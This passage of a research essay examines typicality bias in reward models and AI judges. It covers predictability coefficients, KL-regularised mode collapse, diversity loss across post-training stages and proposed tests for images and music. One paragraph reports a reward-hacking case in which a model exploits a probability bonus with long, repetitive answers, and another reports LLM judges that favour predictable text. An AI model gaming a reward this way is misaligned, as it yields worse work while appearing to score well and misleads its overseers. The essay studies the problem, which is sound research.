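A few seconds are usually enough to hear how clean a recording is, so a model that rated only that should gain little from longer excerpts. For Music Arena pieces lasting one to two minutes, CMI-RM was right 64.2% of the time when given the first ten seconds, 75.7% when it averaged its scores for separate ten-second segments, and 81.1% when it scored the whole piece at once. This suggests that it uses how a piece develops. For longer pieces, though, averaging the segments worked about as well as scoring the first two minutes together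 (67.0% and 67.3%), and longer excerpts helped little on the benchmark's own pairs.

A stricter test would compare songs of the same genre from the same generator, matched for recording quality. Newer collections of ratings could help. *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) uses 1,569 mostly human-made songs, with separate expert ratings for melody, singing, arrangement and audio quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MADB*, collected ratings on ten dimensions for 9,999 tracks. If SongEval's scores predicted melody ratings among songs of the same genre and audio quality, the scores would reflect something about the music other than closeness to pop or a clean recording.

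## Direct measurement of a preference for predictable text

Researchers can calculate how typical a text is, whereas for pictures and songs they mostly have to infer typicality from indirect signs, such as closeness to an average face or resemblance to pop. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A passage's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives an average that is comparable between long and short passages and is higher for more predictable text.

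### The typicality coefficient

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the reward behind people's choices as a sum:

reward = true merit + α × log-probability + noise.

The log-probability comes from a base model, which was trained only to continue text and had no training on human preferences. The coefficient α is how much predictability adds to the reward when merit is equal, like the half-point bonus for ease in the invented example with four images.

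Zhang and colleagues expected α to be positive for psychological reasons. They cite the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things by encountering them often, and work by Reber and colleagues on processing fluency. They also cite evidence that people accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

Estimating α requires comparing answers of equal merit. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers to prompts that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as merit and helpfulness as the reward. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then used the Bradley-Terry rule to predict which answer was rated more helpful from the difference in average log-probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65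 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

The preference for predictable text is modest but clearly above zero. At an α of 0.57, an answer that is more predictable by one nat per token (nats are the units of natural-log probabilities), which is a large gap, should win 64% of the time. For a gap of one standard deviation, about 0.6 nats, the more predictable answer should win about 59% of the time.

One of two correct answers can still be clearer or more complete, and raters should find it more helpful. Because the regression has only one predictor, α also includes the effect of any merit that tends to accompany predictability. For example, a garbled sentence is both hard to predict and worse. Bland, generic answers could bias the estimate in the other direction, since they are predictable but not very useful.

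The formula also can't hold at every level of predictability. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a language model rewarded for following instructions, with a bonus for probable wording. Its average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while the quality of its answers fell from 3.98 to 1.91. They became more than three times as long and very repetitive. Repetition is easy to predict, so in text too, a very high probability can reflect simplicity rather than typicality. People presumably dislike such answers, so α must become negative at some point, as in Berlyne's inverted U.

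### Why a positive coefficient narrows a generator's output

The earlier sections used the exact solution for training with a KL penalty without deriving it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before training and π(y) its probability afterwards. Training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

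where r(y) is the reward and the probabilities must add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to π(y), with a multiplier λ for that constraint, gives

r(y) − β (log π(y) − log π₀(y) + 1) + λ = 0,

and therefore

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant.

Now replace r(y) with merit plus α log π₀(y). The noise term in the model of Zhang and colleagues depends only on the prompt, so it disappears into the constant. Collecting terms and taking exponentials gives

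π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(merit(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

For answers of equal merit, the second factor is the same, so training raises their original probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and training shifts probability from the less probable of these answers to the more probable ones.

Suppose a model generates one of three equally good jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The table shows their shares after training if α is 0.5.

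| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | γ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 58.2% | 27.1% | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

With an α of zero, the shares would stay at 50%, 30% and 20% however weak the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make this point about any answers with equal rewards in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. But when the penalty is weak, a small error in the reward can change the shares greatly. If α is zero but an error adds 0.1 to joke C's reward, its share rises from 20% to 40% when β is 0.1 and to 97% when β is 0.02, even though it was originally the least typical joke. Narrow output is therefore evidence of a typicality bias only if the surviving answers were the most probable to begin with.

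Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With a β of 0.1, γ is then 1.06 instead of 6.7.

The measured bias could narrow a generator's output considerably even with an exponent of only 1.06, because there are so many possible unusual answers. Suppose that typical and unusual answers each start with half the total probability, and that the typical ones are more predictable by 0.6 nats per token. The resulting bonus of 0.34 multiplies their odds by 31 when β is 0.1, which raises their share to 97%. However, putting 0.57 directly into the formula for γ misstates the size of the effect on individual answers.

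### Predictability in reward models and model judges

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that if raters favour predictable text, even a reward model that estimates their preferences perfectly will inherit the bias. A real reward model might have a stronger or weaker bias than its raters.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models on one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More common words scored significantly higher in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing, in eight for the greatest and in seven for the worst. Positive words are common in English, which could explain part of this. After controlling for how positive each word is, the effect was significant in two, five and eight models, respectively.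 The preference for common words is most convincing for the "worst" question, but a word's frequency in English is a poor guide to how predictable it is as an answer to a particular question.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used longer answers and a more specific measure. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the median of the other nine. The correlations between this measure and the scores of five reward models averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Subtracting the median removes the predictability common to all the language models, so these correlations concern a particular model's style and provide little evidence about typicality in general.

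Language models that act as judges provide more direct evidence. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' choices with people's choices on the same pairs of chatbot answers. Most of the models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, whether or not they had written it. Because both judged the same pairs, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference unless the models also responded to quality differently.

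A scorer's preference can even be the opposite of people's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of 0.36 with reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. These features don't measure predictability, but the result shows why researchers need to estimate α separately for a score and for its raters.

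### The same models as writers and judges

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of fairly small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training, which none of the studies above did. Each family starts with a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

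Nik Khah and Bahreini had all seven versions write very short stories, 20 for each of ten prompts. They used the other family's base model to measure how surprising each story was per token. They also showed each version 200 pairs of stories from the other family, asked which story in each pair was better, and recorded the probabilities the version gave to answering "A" or "B", averaged over both orders of presentation. They then estimated how much these probabilities depended on predictability, holding length fixed.

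The last two columns of the table give the percentage-point change in the probability of picking a story when it is one nat per token more predictable. A negative number means the judge favoured less predictable stories.

| Version | Surprise of its own stories, relative to base | Effect of predictability on its judgements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | Not applicable | 5.7 | 1 to 12 |
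| OLMo-2 fine-tuned | −9.2% | 4.8 | −1 to 11 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | 6.4 | −3 to 16 |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | 6.9 | −3 to 18 |
| Zephyr base | Not applicable | −2.4 | −6 to 1 |
| Zephyr fine-tuned | −24.9% | −2.3 | −8 to 2 |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | −7.6 | −20 to 3 |

Training made the stories more predictable, but the judgements barely shifted towards favouring predictable stories. For OLMo-2, that preference was already present in the base model, and the estimated increase by the final stage was about half a percentage point on an average pair. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out a larger increase, but the 95% upper bounds are at most 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs with the widest gaps. For comparison, the HelpSteer coefficient of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 points per nat, though it was estimated on different kinds of text.

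The two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, and later stages produce more predictable text, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to distinguish from a preference for a particular stage. When Nik Khah and Bahreini controlled for stage, some of the estimates changed sign. They therefore claim only that they did not detect the expected increase.

The wording of the question also mattered. When asked which story was more creative, the trained versions no longer reliably chose a story over the same words in scrambled order, and Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. A model's answer about quality may depend on how it interprets the question. The answer also differs from the reward that shaped the model's writing, so training could have rewarded predictable text without changing how the model judges stories.

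### Other causes of predictable and narrow output

The timing is stronger evidence that models can learn to write predictably by imitating predictable examples, without a reward for typicality. Almost all of the fall in surprise came with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, and DPO did not reduce surprise further.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a similar pattern for diversity in Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

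| Training route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7% | 93% |

The Think version learned from the reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct version's examples came from more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data strongly affect when and how sharply diversity falls. Fine-tuning does not necessarily reduce diversity, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the direction of the error depends on the model and the data.

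Preferences may still contribute to the loss of diversity. DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct version, and the models that supplied the fine-tuning examples may have learned from people who favoured typical text. But a reward for correctness alone can also reduce diversity. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning with such a reward removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct version. That training had no KL penalty, so the rule that equally rewarded outputs keep their original proportions did not apply.

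So a loss of variety in text, like preference mode collapse in images, is not enough to show that the reward favours typical outputs.

### A similar test for images and music

A researcher could estimate α for an image or music score with pairs of outputs for the same prompt, using a regression such as

difference in score = *a* × difference in merit + α × difference in log-probability + *c* × difference in compressibility.

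The log-probabilities should come from a generator without preference training. The compressibility term helps separate simplicity from typicality, and a squared log-probability term would allow for an inverted U. The researcher would fit the same equation to people's choices between the same outputs. Because scores come on different scales, the researcher would compare the ratio α/*a*, which shows how much merit a gain in typicality is worth. If the ratio were higher for the score than for people, the score would depend too heavily on typicality. A positive *a* would mean that the score also tracks merit beyond typicality and simplicity.

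The main difficulty with images is that fine detail dominates their probability. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. If film grain lowers the log-probability by 0.01 nats per number, the total falls by about 7,900 nats. Replacing an ordinary subject with one a thousand times rarer lowers it by only about 7 nats. A regression on raw log-probability would therefore mostly measure people's taste for grain. The autoencoder measure of how easily a face is processed has a similar problem with wrinkles and hair.

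Text has a milder version of this problem. *QUIET* (2026), a test of creative writing, avoids token probabilities because they mostly reflect how common the words are rather than how original the idea is. It turns each answer into a vector and measures its distance from the average of 12 models' answers. The equivalent for images is the distance from an average vector, as in the typicality test suggested for trained image generators. Another option is to subtract the log-probability under a second image model, as Fein and colleagues do for text. This should remove much of the effect of fine detail, but also any typicality that both models capture.

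Finding pairs of equal merit is even harder. Nik Khah and Bahreini used Zephyr's final version to try to make pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. They rated some of the stories for coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which were meant to be more predictable.

| How they obtained the less predictable story | Gap in surprise, nats per token | Coherence of less predictable stories | Coherence of the others |
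|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an improbable story | −0.03 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Making the choice of words more random | 0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Selecting from ordinary stories | 0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking for an improbable story did not work, and the other two methods produced some stories that contradicted themselves. In six of the eight rated pairs, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story. The sample is small, but it shows how a preference for coherence could look like a preference for predictability, perhaps in HelpSteer too.

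Pictures and music have no close equivalent of a correctness rating, but expert judgements of separate qualities are one substitute. *TASTE* (2026), a collection of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, includes judgements of colour harmony, typography and visual hierarchy. Matching designs on these judgements would help measure the typicality bias, but if designers find familiar colour schemes more harmonious, matching would also hide part of that bias.

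Another possibility is to edit pictures the way Bharadwaj and colleagues edited text. They rewrote each answer to add a feature, rewrote the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Both versions of a picture would then have traces of editing, which would reduce the problem that affected the tests with edited faces and emotions.

Piano music is probably the easiest place to start. Jonason and colleagues trained a generator that writes notes rather than sound, so the version from before reward training can give a probability for each note, unaffected by recording quality. Playing every piece on the same sampled piano would keep the sound similar. In HelpSteer, the margin of 0.07 came from 6,874 pairs. If the bias in music were as strong as in HelpSteer, and the pieces varied as much in predictability, about 840 pairs of equally good pieces would give a margin of 0.2, which would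 leave a good chance of detecting the bias.
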